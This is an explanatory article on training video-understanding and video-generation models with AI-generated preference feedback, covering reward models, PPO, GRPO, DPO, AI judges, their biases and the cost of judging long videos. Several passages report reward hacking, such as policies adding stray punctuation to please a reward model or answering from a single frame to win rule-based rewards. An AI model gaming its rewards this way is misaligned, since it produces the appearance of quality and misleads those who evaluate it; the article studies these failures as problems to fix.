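# AI-generated preference feedback for video understanding and video generation

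## What does it mean to train a video model on another model's judgments?

AI-generated preference feedback is a way to train one AI model on another's judgments. The model being trained, called the policy, produces two or more outputs for the same input. A second model, the judge, rates them, ranks them, or accepts some and rejects others. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs like the favoured ones more likely. In the earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people do the judging. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces them with an AI model, mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. Researchers developed RLAIF on text and later applied it to video, where the policy may be a model that interprets video or one that generates it.

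### Models that watch and models that generate

A video-language model takes in a video and a question and writes a text answer. It typically has two parts: a vision encoder, which turns frames into numerical features that line up with language, and a large language model, which writes an answer from those features (Shi, Glatt and colleagues, *Oracle-RLAIF*, 2025). After general pretraining, developers usually train the model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model then writes fluently, but it may describe things that never happen in the video. *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a shortage of good training data that combines video and text.

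A video generator takes a text prompt, sometimes with a first frame, and produces a video. Most current generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add varying amounts of random noise to real videos and have a network predict the noise. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until a clean video remains. This usually happens in a latent space, a compressed representation much smaller than the video itself, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Compressing the video in both time and space makes large generators practical, but Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of how developers refine generators after pretraining, note that it also makes fine control of motion harder.

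Pretraining teaches a generator to resemble its data, which are mostly ordinary web videos. According to Li and colleagues, the typical result is something like an average of those videos, often blurred or nearly still. Example answers and videos show a model what to produce, but it takes preferences to show it which of its own attempts was worse.

### From a comparison to a training signal

The basic unit is the preference pair: two outputs for the same input, one marked as better. To turn many such pairs into a score, researchers nearly always use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a number r, its reward, and assumes that

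P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If two videos have the same reward, each wins half the time. If video A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The win rate depends only on the gap, so rewards of 7 and 6 imply the same 73% as rewards of 1 and 0. These rewards can therefore show that one video is better than another, but not that either is good.

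A reward model is a network that learns to produce these numbers. Ahn and colleagues, for example, removed a video-language model's last layer, which normally picks the next word, and had the network output a single number instead. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r_better − r_worse) over all the pairs. The loss is about 0.31 when the model ranks a pair correctly with a gap of 1 and about 1.31 when it ranks the pair wrongly by the same gap, so the pairs it gets wrong affect its parameters most.

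The policy then trains to earn high rewards while staying close to the starting model. A reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it has seen, so a policy that drifts too far can find bad outputs that score well, which is known as reward hacking. To limit drift, developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google maximised (1 − β) × reward − β × divergence, with β set to 0.05. Their policies still tended to end summaries with stray full stops and spaces, which the researchers suspected was reward hacking and removed before showing the summaries to human raters.

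Four training algorithms recur in the work on video.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and makes the steps that led to better-than-expected results more likely. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, it clips the ratio of each step's new probability to its old one, so the policy gains nothing from moving that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected result and takes up memory.

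*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO draws a group of outputs for one prompt and compares each output's score with the group's average. If four videos score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, and training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. If all four score the same, the comparison provides no training signal.

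Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also needs no separate reward model. It trains on preference pairs, raising the probability of the better output and lowering that of the worse one, both relative to the frozen starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that this relative change can serve as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the restraint on drift from the starting model is built into the method.

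Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is the simplest of them. The policy learns to imitate its own outputs, with each one weighted by its reward. If the reward is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", the policy copies the accepted outputs and ignores the rest, so nothing directly lowers the probability of the rejected ones.

These recipes look more different than they are. Furuta, Zen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback*, derived both DPO and RWR from a single objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, and concluded that neither is better in principle. In practice the two behaved differently in their experiments. But their argument shifts attention from the algorithm to the feedback: a policy can only become as good as the scores allow. (A diffusion model cannot readily compute the probability of a finished video, so generators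 need adapted versions of these losses.)

### From written principles to a judge's prompt

AI feedback began with text models. Training a harmless assistant took tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read through and work out what they taught together. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a short list of written principles. They first had a model criticise and revise its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned it on the revisions. Next, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a second model received the conversation, both answers and a principle as a multiple-choice question. Under one principle, the second model had to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

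The researchers recorded the probabilities that the second model gave to options (A) and (B), so a label could be 70/30 as well as all or nothing. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust than using a single principle. They collected 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels. The evaluation was somewhat uneven, though, because the instructions now told crowdworkers to mark down evasive answers, while the older human labels had probably rewarded them.

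Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, training one policy on human preferences and another on AI preferences, then having people judge the results. For summaries, raters preferred the AI-feedback policy to the SFT model 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy to the SFT model 73% of the time. The two policies tied when compared directly. Part of the gain came from both policies writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the figures to 59% and 61%. On harmless dialogue, 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers were harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy. AI feedback also helped when the judge was the same size as the policy, with raters preferring the trained policy to the SFT model 68% of the time. Even at 2023 rates, an AI label cost about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human label.

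The same experiments showed that AI judges favour an answer for its place in the prompt, a bias that every later user of such judges has to deal with. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their smallest judge chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, and their largest in 18%. To counter this, they asked each judge twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

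Position bias is part of a more general difference between human and AI raters. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that an AI model does, so the results depend on how close those probabilities are. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback as the reverse. Noise partly cancels out over many labels, but a bias the labels share does not, so a policy trained on them will learn that bias.

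A principle stated without detail leaves much for the judge to interpret, so researchers soon began defining their criteria. For summaries, Lee and colleagues defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in the prompt and asked the judge to reason before choosing. Agreement with human labels rose only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but in 59% of comparisons raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on these judgments over those from the policy trained with the plainer prompt.

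Prompts for video judges follow the same pattern with different criteria. Furuta and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro eight frames from a generated video and the task the video was meant to show, such as taking one body spray from a row of similar ones. They told it to check whether the action flowed smoothly from frame to frame, whether the movement obeyed physics, whether the video completed the task, and whether objects moved or overlapped inconsistently. It then had to answer with one word, accept or reject. They also told it to reject for "the slightest errors" and, immediately afterward, not to be "too strict". Gemini's verdicts therefore depend on how it balances these two instructions, and the generator learns from those verdicts.

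### Four sources of a score

Not every automatic score is AI feedback in this sense. Even in RLHF, a model computes the rewards during training, because people could not score the policy's outputs fast enough. RLHF and RLAIF differ in whether people or a model labelled the pairs. The scores in video research come from four sources, and each fails in a different way.

| Source of the score | Example | Main source of error |
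|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI judge | Furuta and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro accept or reject each generated video | The judge's biases and the wording of the prompt |
| Reward model trained on AI labels | Ahn and colleagues trained one on 40,000 preferences from their own video-language model | The judge's biases, plus mistakes in learning them |
| Reward model trained on human labels | VideoReward, which Li and colleagues describe, rates visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt | The raters' habits, plus mistakes in learning them |
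| Fixed metric | Optical flow, an estimate of how far things move between frames, which Furuta and colleagues used as a reward for motion | Whatever the measurement leaves out |

The choice between a prompted judge and a reward model depends partly on compute. A trained reward model takes little compute to run, but it learned from the outputs of an early policy and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. A prompted judge needs no training and can score whatever the policy now produces, but each score requires a call to a large model. When Lee and colleagues had a small judge score summaries directly from 1 to 10, human raters preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size. In a related approach, Shi and colleagues have a stronger model rank answers to video questions instead of scoring them.

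Papers do not always separate these sources of feedback. Furuta and colleagues list HPSv2, a model trained on human choices between images, among their "metric-based" rewards alongside optical flow. A metric is fixed if nobody trained it on opinions about quality, even if it contains a neural network, as their optical flow estimate does.

### Why video is harder

A model judging text can read the whole answer, but a model judging video usually gets only a sample of frames, eight in the work of Furuta and colleagues and 50 in the video-language model of Ahn and colleagues. It can't detect a cup that vanishes and returns between two sampled frames. Other faults are visible only when frames are compared. Each image of a woman crossing a room may be flawless while her face slowly turns into someone else's, and such small errors build up as a video gets longer. Scoring frames one by one would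 miss this drift. It could also favour stillness, since a video with little movement has few chances to go visibly wrong, and Li and colleagues report that pretrained generators already tend towards stillness.

The training signal also carries little detail. A generator typically gets one score for a whole clip, after many steps of noise removal, with no indication of which step caused a fault. More human labels would help, but they are harder to get than for text. In Lee and colleagues' cost estimate, a rater reads about 300 words to compare two summaries. A rater comparing two videos has to watch both and check several things at once, including motion, identity, physics and the match to the prompt. Furuta and colleagues generated 15,360 videos from only 120 prompts for a single round of training, and every video needed a label.

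## How does a model that answers questions about videos learn from AI judgments?

A video-language model can learn from AI judgments even when it is its own judge. Ahn and colleagues showed this in August 2024 with VLM-RLAIF. They had the model compare pairs of its own answers, trained a reward model on its choices, and then used PPO to train the original model to get higher rewards. In October 2025 Shi and colleagues dropped the reward model and had a stronger model rank the answers directly, a method they call Oracle-RLAIF. Other teams use rules instead of a judge when the correct answer is known, and check the model's answer against it.

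### VLM-RLAIF: a model judges its own answers

Ahn and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about still images, on 327,000 examples about videos. About 80,000 came from existing instruction data and 67,000 from question sets that people had labelled. ChatGPT wrote the other 180,000 from people's detailed descriptions of each object in a video and what it did. The researchers trained the model on examples with short answers first, then on those with long answers, because they took length as a rough sign of difficulty.

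The SFT model then wrote two answers to each question and judged them itself. To judge them, it received the video, a written description of the video, the question, both answers and a prompt with rules for choosing. The researchers produced the description by cutting the video into segments, having the model caption each one and joining the captions. The model named the better answer and explained its choice. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) goes further and gives the judge text in place of frames.

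This produced 40,000 preference pairs. Training a 13-billion-parameter (13B) version of the SFT model on these pairs produced the reward model. Finally, a 7B policy answered questions from a set of 100,000 examples, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO used the scores to update the policy. This last stage did not use the judge.

The trained policy did much better than the SFT model on three sets of questions about short web videos. Accuracy rose from 67.2% to 76.4% on MSVD-QA, from 52.4% to 63.0% on MSRVTT-QA and from 44.1% to 57.3% on ActivityNet-QA. ChatGPT judged whether answers were correct. The ActivityNet-QA gain calls for some caution because Shi and colleagues report that the reward model's training used captions of ActivityNet videos, which they consider an unfair advantage on that set.

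Little of the gain came from the larger reward model passing its knowledge to the smaller policy. With a 7B reward model, accuracy on the three sets was still 75.1%, 61.0% and 56.1%. Results also improved steadily as Ahn and colleagues raised the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 40,000.

They also tested the captions, using a benchmark on which ChatGPT rates longer answers out of 5. The SFT model scored 2.79 for correctness, and training on verdicts made without captions raised this to 3.26. The score rose to 3.44 with a caption of the whole video as a single segment, and to 3.63 with captions of three segments. Scores for understanding the order of events also rose at each step, from 2.28 for the SFT model to 2.78, 2.97 and 3.23. Consistency between answers to related questions peaked at 3.36 with one segment and was 3.32 with three.

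More than half of the gain in correctness therefore came without any captions. This is surprising for a model judging its own work, but picking the better of two answers may be easier than writing a good one. The captions added no outside knowledge, since the same model wrote them. They did describe each part of the video more closely, and the researchers think this helped the judge notice details. Alternatively, the judge may have preferred a style of answer that ChatGPT also rates highly. Tests with fixed answers can help distinguish these explanations, and the next group of researchers ran one.

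### Oracle-RLAIF: a stronger model ranks the answers

Shi and colleagues began from the same 7B SFT model. For each question, the policy writes five answers, and GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, ranks them by quality and relevance to the video. The researchers call GPT-4o the oracle and treat its ranking as correct. It ranks new answers throughout training, so there is no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. They also tried groups of three, four and ten answers. Accuracy generally rose as the group size increased to five, then fell at ten.

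Ordinary GRPO needs a score for each answer, but a ranking gives only an order. The method therefore compares two rankings of the policy's answers. One comes from the oracle, and the other sorts the answers from most to least probable under the policy. Because the method calculates this probability by adding up the log-probabilities of every word, long answers tend to fall near the bottom of the second ranking regardless of quality.

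Ranks run from 0 for the top answer to 4 for the last. The method weights them with a version of discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure from the evaluation of search engines that counts mistakes near the top of a list most heavily:

DCG(rank) = [1 / (1 + rank)] / log₂(2 + rank)

penalty = 1 − DCG(policy's rank) / DCG(oracle's rank)

advantage = average penalty in the group − this answer's penalty

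The advantage replaces GRPO's usual comparison of scores, so a positive one should make an answer more likely and a negative one less likely.

The printed formula does not produce the values in the paper's examples. Suppose the oracle ranks an answer first (rank 0) and the policy ranks it second (rank 1). DCG(0) is 1 and DCG(1) is 0.5 / 1.585, so the ratio is about 0.315, but the paper gives 0.7925. That value comes from log₂(2 + rank) / (1 + rank), which multiplies by the logarithm instead of dividing by it. The same function matches the paper's other values for a top-ranked answer.

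| Policy's rank for the oracle's top answer | Ratio from the printed formula | Ratio in the paper's example | Advantage in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | +0.289 |
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.793 | +0.081 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.667 | −0.045 |
| 3 | 0.108 | 0.581 | −0.131 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 0.517 | −0.194 |

The choice of function changes how strictly the method scores a near miss. In the paper's example, putting the best answer second still gives a small positive advantage, but the printed formula would give a slightly negative one, about −0.02.

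The direction of the update is more puzzling. In the last row, the oracle ranks an answer as the best of the five, and the policy gives it the lowest probability. Training should raise this answer's probability the most, but its advantage is negative, so GRPO would lower that probability further. Reversing the sign doesn't fix the problem, because training would then discourage a top-ranked answer that already has a high probability under the policy.

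The penalty also goes wrong when the policy makes the opposite mistake and ranks the oracle's worst answer first. The ratio is then 12.9 with the printed formula and 1.93 with the function behind the examples. Either way the penalty is negative, so it acts as a bonus, although the paper states that penalties always lie between 0 and 1. The code that produced the results may well differ from the equations, so the equations can't reliably explain why the method worked until someone compares the two.

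### A retest with fixed answers

Shi and colleagues ran the more informative of their tests on Video-MME, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. They tested the VLM-RLAIF model that Ahn and colleagues had released, the SFT model it started from, and two versions of Oracle-RLAIF, one with GPT-4o as the ranker and the other with PaliGemma 2, an open Google model with 10 billion parameters.

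| Accuracy on Video-MME, short and medium videos | SFT model | VLM-RLAIF | Oracle-RLAIF, GPT-4o | Oracle-RLAIF, PaliGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 37.5% | 36.9% | 43.2% | 39.9% |
| Time | 48.2% | 38.8% | 50.1% | 48.1% |
| Actions | 32.9% | 29.6% | 38.1% | 33.8% |
| Objects | 39.5% | 36.8% | 49.0% | 42.1% |
| Counting | 19.6% | 19.4% | 29.5% | 26.6% |
| Space | 43.3% | 45.1% | 43.4% | 39.2% |
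| Summary of the video | 50.1% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 45.8% |

VLM-RLAIF had gained 9 to 13 points on the older question sets, but on the retest it did no better than the model it started from. The overall difference of 0.6 points could be noise, but the drop on questions about time, from 48.2% to 38.8%, is harder to dismiss. On the benchmark that ChatGPT rated, the same training had raised the score for understanding the order of events by almost a full point. Training on longer written answers may have made the model worse at choosing an option, which would be a problem of format. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have rewarded answers that sounded better informed than they were. The retest can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the earlier gains did not carry over to a test with an answer key.

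Shi and colleagues say ranking gave their policy, Oracle-RLAIF, a better grasp of time and cause, citing its 11.3-point lead over VLM-RLAIF on questions about time. But Oracle-RLAIF scores only 1.9 points above the SFT model it started from on those questions, which suggests that most of the lead comes from VLM-RLAIF scoring below that model. Oracle-RLAIF improves more clearly on the SFT model in recognising objects and counting, by nearly 10 points each.

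Ranking did not help with spatial questions or summaries. The researchers suggest this is because these questions are more ambiguous or abstract and the training data contained too few good examples. One question they class as spatial is which holiday a video was probably recorded during, and a model may learn little about that from ranked answers to other questions.

The two systems differ in the judge, the number of answers, the form of the feedback and the training algorithm, so the overall lead of 6.3 points cannot be credited to any one difference. Two further experiments help separate the effect of ranking from that of using GPT-4o. When PaliGemma 2 ranked the answers instead, the gain over the SFT model fell from 5.7 points to 2.4, which suggests that the quality of the judge matters considerably, although PaliGemma also needed a simpler prompt. The researchers also ranked answers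 by the scores of Ahn and colleagues' reward model and trained on those rankings with the same algorithm. On the three older question sets, training on GPT-4o's rankings worked as well or better.

The comparison has other limits. Shi and colleagues could not fully reproduce VLM-RLAIF because some of the published scripts were missing, and on the older question sets they compared their method with their own slightly weaker copy. The Video-MME test uses the original model but leaves out long videos. The base model is also old, as it builds on LLaMA 2, a language model from 2023. Shi and colleagues want to see the method tried on newer models such as Qwen3-VL. An 8B version of Qwen3-VL scores 64.0% on Video-MME before any such training, and it has probably already learned much of what GPT-4o taught the older model.

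### Checking answers by rule

Training doesn't need a judge when a question has a known answer. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) applied to video the approach of DeepSeek-R1, a text model that learned to reason from rewards for correct final answers. The policy writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a short program compares that answer with the known one. This comparison is a fixed metric in the sense used above, and GRPO uses its scores directly. The survey *Video-LMM Post-Training* (2025) lists more than ten video models that use GRPO and describes it as a popular choice for video reasoning.

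Another model still helped prepare the training data. Feng and colleagues had the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write out reasoning for 165,000 questions, and used that reasoning for supervised fine-tuning of the 7B version. They then used a second set of about 260,000 questions for reinforcement learning. More than half of these were about still images, because hard questions about video were scarce.

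A rule that checks only the final answer can reward shortcuts, such as answering a question about a whole video from a single frame. *MUSEG* (2025) reports that simple rewards for accuracy and format, which work well on text, work less well on questions about time in video. To encourage the policy to pay attention to order, Feng and colleagues had it answer each video question eight times with the frames in order and four times with the frames shuffled. If the ordered frames led to a larger share of correct answers, each correct answer from the ordered group earned an extra reward of 0.3.

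The text describes the bonus this way, but the formula also grants it when the shares are equal. For example, if four of eight answers are right with ordered frames and two of four are right with shuffled frames, the correct answers get the bonus even though the order made no difference. The method still seemed to help. With 16 frames per video, the SFT model scored 52.8% on Video-MME, ordinary GRPO raised this to 54.5%, and GRPO with the bonus reached 57.4%.

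The number of frames mattered as much as the training. The untrained 7B model, prompted to reason step by step, rose from 53.1% with 16 frames to 59.6% with 64. Video-R1's lead over it shrank from 4.3 points to 1.8 over the same range. Comparing these scores with Oracle-RLAIF's 43.2% doesn't show which kind of feedback is better, because the base models and the selection of videos differ.

Rules can also give partial credit. *OneThinker* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to finding when an event happens and where an object is. For timing, the reward is the overlap between the predicted and correct spans, divided by the total time they cover together. If an event lasts from second 12 to second 22, a prediction of second 10 to second 20 overlaps it by 8 seconds out of 12 and earns 0.67. The table shows how the two projects reward different kinds of question.

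| Kind of question | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Match with the key |
| Number | Match with the key |
| Text visible in the video or image | Share of words that are wrong, compared with the correct text |
| Time of an event | Overlap between time spans |
| Position of an object | Overlap between boxes drawn around it |
| Free-form answer | Shared words and phrases in Video-R1; a reward model in OneThinker |
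| Caption | A reward model in OneThinker |

These rewards vary by different amounts, so some tasks can dominate training. OneThinker therefore scales each reward by a running average of how much rewards for that task vary. Reinforcement learning helped most on questions with graded rewards. Compared with SFT alone, ordinary GRPO raised the average score for locating events from 31.8 to 46.9, but raised question answering only from 67.0 to 67.2. Adding the scaling raised these scores to 49.7 and 69.8. On Video-MME, OneThinker reached 66.5%, up from 64.0% for the Qwen3-VL model it started from.

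Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to check, but a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the video. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and options from six benchmarks without the videos, and it kept about half of its accuracy. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, it scored 80.6% with the video and 47.6% without it, while random guessing would score 20%. The researchers also had people relabel LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, and corrected 20.5% of the answers in its key. These benchmarks are used for testing, but training on questions with the same flaws would reward correct guesses and sometimes penalize correct answers.

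*EVA* (2026) returns to using a second model, in order to discourage guessing. EVA is an agent that chooses which frames of a video to look at. On multiple-choice questions, a copy of its base model receives the question and the last frames EVA retrieved, and answers independently. The copy does not judge quality. EVA gets the reward only if both answers match the answer key, so it cannot rely on its own guess from the options and must also find frames that lead the copy to the right answer. The copy might guess too, so the safeguard is only partial.

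### Questions that still need a judge

Rules begin to fail on free-form answers. Video-R1 and EVA score these with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference. If the reference is "the man closes the door", the answer "the man opens the door" is wrong, but four of its five words match, and it averages 0.7 across the three versions of ROUGE that both systems use. The answer "he shuts it" is right but scores 0. The suggested threshold for counting such answers as correct in Video-R1's shuffled-frame method is 0.5, so the method would accept the wrong answer and reject the right one.

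OneThinker uses a reward model, POLAR-7B, that receives the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and scores how similar the two answers are. This is easier than GPT-4o's task in Oracle-RLAIF, because POLAR-7B only compares two pieces of text and doesn't have to interpret the video. But it needs a reference answer for every question, and it can't properly reward a true detail that the reference leaves out.

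Captions are especially hard to check because two accurate descriptions of one video may have little in common. *MVRCap* (2026) tries to make checking easier by asking questions about the events in a video and their causes, then rewarding captions that allow those questions to be answered correctly. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) judges separate claims about what is visible instead of giving one overall score. Both methods make it clearer what the policy got right or wrong. But matching a claim to a freely worded caption still takes some understanding of language, so simply comparing words isn't enough.

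Turning every open question into a multiple-choice one would remove the need for a judge, but it would train a different skill. On LVBench, Piercy and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the right option 84.1% of the time. When they removed the options and had it write its own answers, its accuracy was 63.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and 56.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. Across all their tests, switching graders changed the measured accuracy of the same answers by up to 11.9 points, even though both graders were given the correct answers.

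A judge has a harder task when there is no reference answer, as with a new video or a request to explain what matters in a scene. It must work out what happened from the video, or from someone else's description of it, and then decide which true details belong in the answer. The same applies when it must choose between two correct answers and one is clearer or more useful.

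## How can a judge assess an answer about a long video, and at what cost?

A model reads text and images in small units called tokens, and it costs more to run the more tokens it reads. Suppose a judge samples an hour-long video at one frame a second and each frame takes 200 tokens. It reads 3,600 frames, or 720,000 tokens, before it reaches the answer. A real model may need more. *LongVPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the open model InternVL2.5 that work out at about 256 tokens a frame.

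If the judge scores five answers separately, it reads the video five times, using 3.6 million tokens, unless the software keeps the processed frames between calls. Comparing the answers in pairs takes 20 readings, or 14.4 million tokens, because five answers make ten pairs and the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias.

Processing the whole video doesn't guarantee an accurate reading either. Huang and colleagues inserted one picture at different points in a long video and asked InternVL2.5 about it. Accuracy dropped sharply at around 800 frames, and at around 1,000 the model stopped following the instructions for how to answer. When they placed a short video inside a long run of blank frames, the model did worse if the video was near the middle. The tests covered question answering rather than judging, but a judge of the same design would probably have the same trouble.

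### Reading less of the video

The table continues the illustration, with five answers about one hour of video. Each way of saving tokens leaves a different gap.

| What the judge reads | Tokens for five answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame, once per answer | 3,600,000 | Details buried in a very long input |
| 16 evenly spaced frames per answer | 16,000 | Anything between those frames |
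| A 150-token caption for each minute | About 774,000, nearly all of it to write the captions | Anything the captions omit or get wrong |
| 60 selected frames per answer | 60,000, plus the cost of finding them | Evidence outside the selection |
| Every frame once, with all five answers | 720,000 | Possibly small differences, if there are many answers |

Judges often have to sample frames at even intervals because companies limit how many frames their models accept. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 445 pairs of answers about long videos. Only one answer in each pair matched the answer key. GPT-5.2 could take only 16 frames, or about one every four minutes for an hour-long video, while ByteDance's Seed1.6-VL-Thinking took up to 240. GPT-5.2 was slightly more accurate on the benchmark's general and reasoning questions, but Seed was more accurate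 on long videos, by 69.0% to 63.0%. The extra frames may explain Seed's lead on long videos, although the researchers did not test the same judge with different numbers of frames.

Both scores probably understate the judges. Each judge compared every pair eight times in random order, and a tie counted as an error, so random guessing would score about 36% instead of 50%. Also, 345 of the 445 pairs come from LVBench, where Piercy and colleagues corrected a fifth of the answer key, so some judges may have lost points for correct choices.

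A trained reward model is cheaper to run, but one that judges answers about other videos well may not do so for long ones. Wei and colleagues trained one on 35,000 pairs about videos, labeled using answer keys rather than an AI judge. It was 67.5% accurate on general questions but only 51.7% on long videos, barely above chance for a model that scores answers one at a time. Adding 210,000 pairs about still images raised the long-video figure to 62.2%, and it isn't clear why they helped so much.

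A judge can also skim the video first and then look closely at the parts that matter. The model in *Think with Grounding* (2026) starts with 64 frames at no more than 16 tokens each, about 1,000 in all, and can then view chosen parts at up to 64 tokens a frame. *LongVideo-R1* (2026) rewards a model for finding the right segment without searching too widely. If the answer lies in a two-minute stretch and the model views ten minutes that include it, the model has seen all the relevant footage, but only a fifth of what it viewed was relevant. The location reward combines these two proportions and comes to 0.33. It would be 0.67 if the model viewed only four minutes that included the stretch.

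Both projects train models to answer questions with known answers, and a judge could search in the same way. But the judge has a somewhat different task, because it has to find the frames that could prove an answer wrong. If an answer says that a man returns the keys at the end, the judge has to check the end, even if the question was about the beginning.

Judging all the answers together avoids processing the video repeatedly, without dropping any frames. GPT-4o did this in Oracle-RLAIF, where Shi and colleagues got worse results with ten answers than with five, possibly because a longer list gives the judge more to compare at once. The order of the answers may also influence the judge.

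### LLaVA-Hound-DPO: captions in place of the video

Captions save the most when a judge can reuse them. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* reused captions this way, training its model, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, on feedback from a judge that read only text.

The researchers first took ten evenly spaced frames from each of 900,000 videos, mostly from the general web. They had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, write a detailed caption for each video from its frames, and they pretrained their model on all the captions. ChatGPT then turned 80,000 of the captions into 240,000 questions with reference answers for SFT.

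For the preference data, the SFT model wrote six answers to each of 20,000 questions. ChatGPT received the caption, question, reference answer and one of the model's answers, then wrote a short explanation and gave a score from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness. For each question, the researchers paired a random answer that scored 3 or more with a random one that scored less. They dropped questions whose answers all scored 3 or more or all scored less than 3, which left about 17,000 pairs for DPO.

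The reported cost of the judging is under $20, at ChatGPT's price of $1.50 per million tokens. This looks too low, because $20 buys about 13 million tokens, or 111 for each of the 120,000 answers, and the instructions alone are longer than that. At 700 tokens per answer, the cost would be $126, still far less than the $3,000 that an earlier project on images paid for 10,000 human judgments.

The $20 also excludes the cost of producing the captions. GPT-4V cost $30 per million tokens, so at 200 tokens a frame, showing it ten frames from each of 20,000 videos would cost $1,200. Having it judge all 120,000 answers from the frames would cost $7,200. Captions save money here because each one is used to judge six answers. With only one answer per video, most of the saving would disappear.

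Average accuracy on three sets of questions about short videos rose from 62.65% for the SFT model to 70.75% after DPO. The gain was largest on MSRVTT-QA, from 58.7% to 70.2%. ChatGPT graded these tests, and a slightly different version of it had judged the training answers, so the DPO model may partly have learned ChatGPT's grading preferences. The SFT model's average ranged from 62.65% to 74.83% depending on which of three ChatGPT versions graded it, a wider spread than the gain from training. The DPO model scored 7 to 10 points higher than the SFT model under each version.

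### What a caption judge cannot catch

To test the judge, the researchers compared its scores with those from GPT-4V, which was given the video frames. They sampled 600 videos, with two answers for each, and obtained both GPT-4V scores for 490 of them. The correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.47, so one set of scores accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. When ties were excluded, both judges scored the same answer higher in just over 70% of pairs.

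This is moderate agreement, and the test was set up in a way that fairly strongly favored agreement. The researchers chose only pairs in which ChatGPT already preferred one answer, which left out ties. GPT-4V had also written the captions. If it mislabeled a cello as a double bass in a caption, it might well make the same mistake as a judge, and the two judges would agree on a false answer. However, ChatGPT had a reference answer and GPT-4V did not, which could have made them disagree more. The comparison included no human judgments.

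A judge that reads only a caption can't correct it. Suppose a cook adds salt twice and the caption mentions it once. The judge would probably mark down the correct answer, "twice", and reward "once". If the caption leaves out a clock on the wall, the judge can't tell whether an answer gives the right time. The reference answer doesn't help, because ChatGPT wrote both the question and the reference from the same caption. An error in the caption can affect the scores of all six answers to a question, so sampling more answers will not average it out.

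Long videos make omissions more likely, since ten frames from an hour leave gaps of about six minutes. Captioning every segment fills the gaps, but a judge that reads "a man in a blue shirt" in one caption and "a man at a desk" in another can't tell whether they are the same person. Huang and colleagues show the captioning model its captions of earlier scenes as it describes the next one. This should help it keep track of people and events, though it could also carry an early mistake through the rest of the video.

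### Making one answer worse on purpose

Some researchers rely less on a judge by controlling which parts of the video the model receives. They have the model answer a question once with the relevant part and once without it, so they can expect the second answer to be worse.

The two answers should otherwise be as similar as possible. The LLaVA-Hound researchers tried a simpler method, marking the reference answer as better and the model's own answer as worse, and accuracy fell about 3 points below the SFT model's. ChatGPT had written the reference answers, so the two answers in each pair probably differed in style as well as accuracy, and the policy may have learned the style. When the same model writes both answers and only the frames change, style is less likely to reveal which answer is better.

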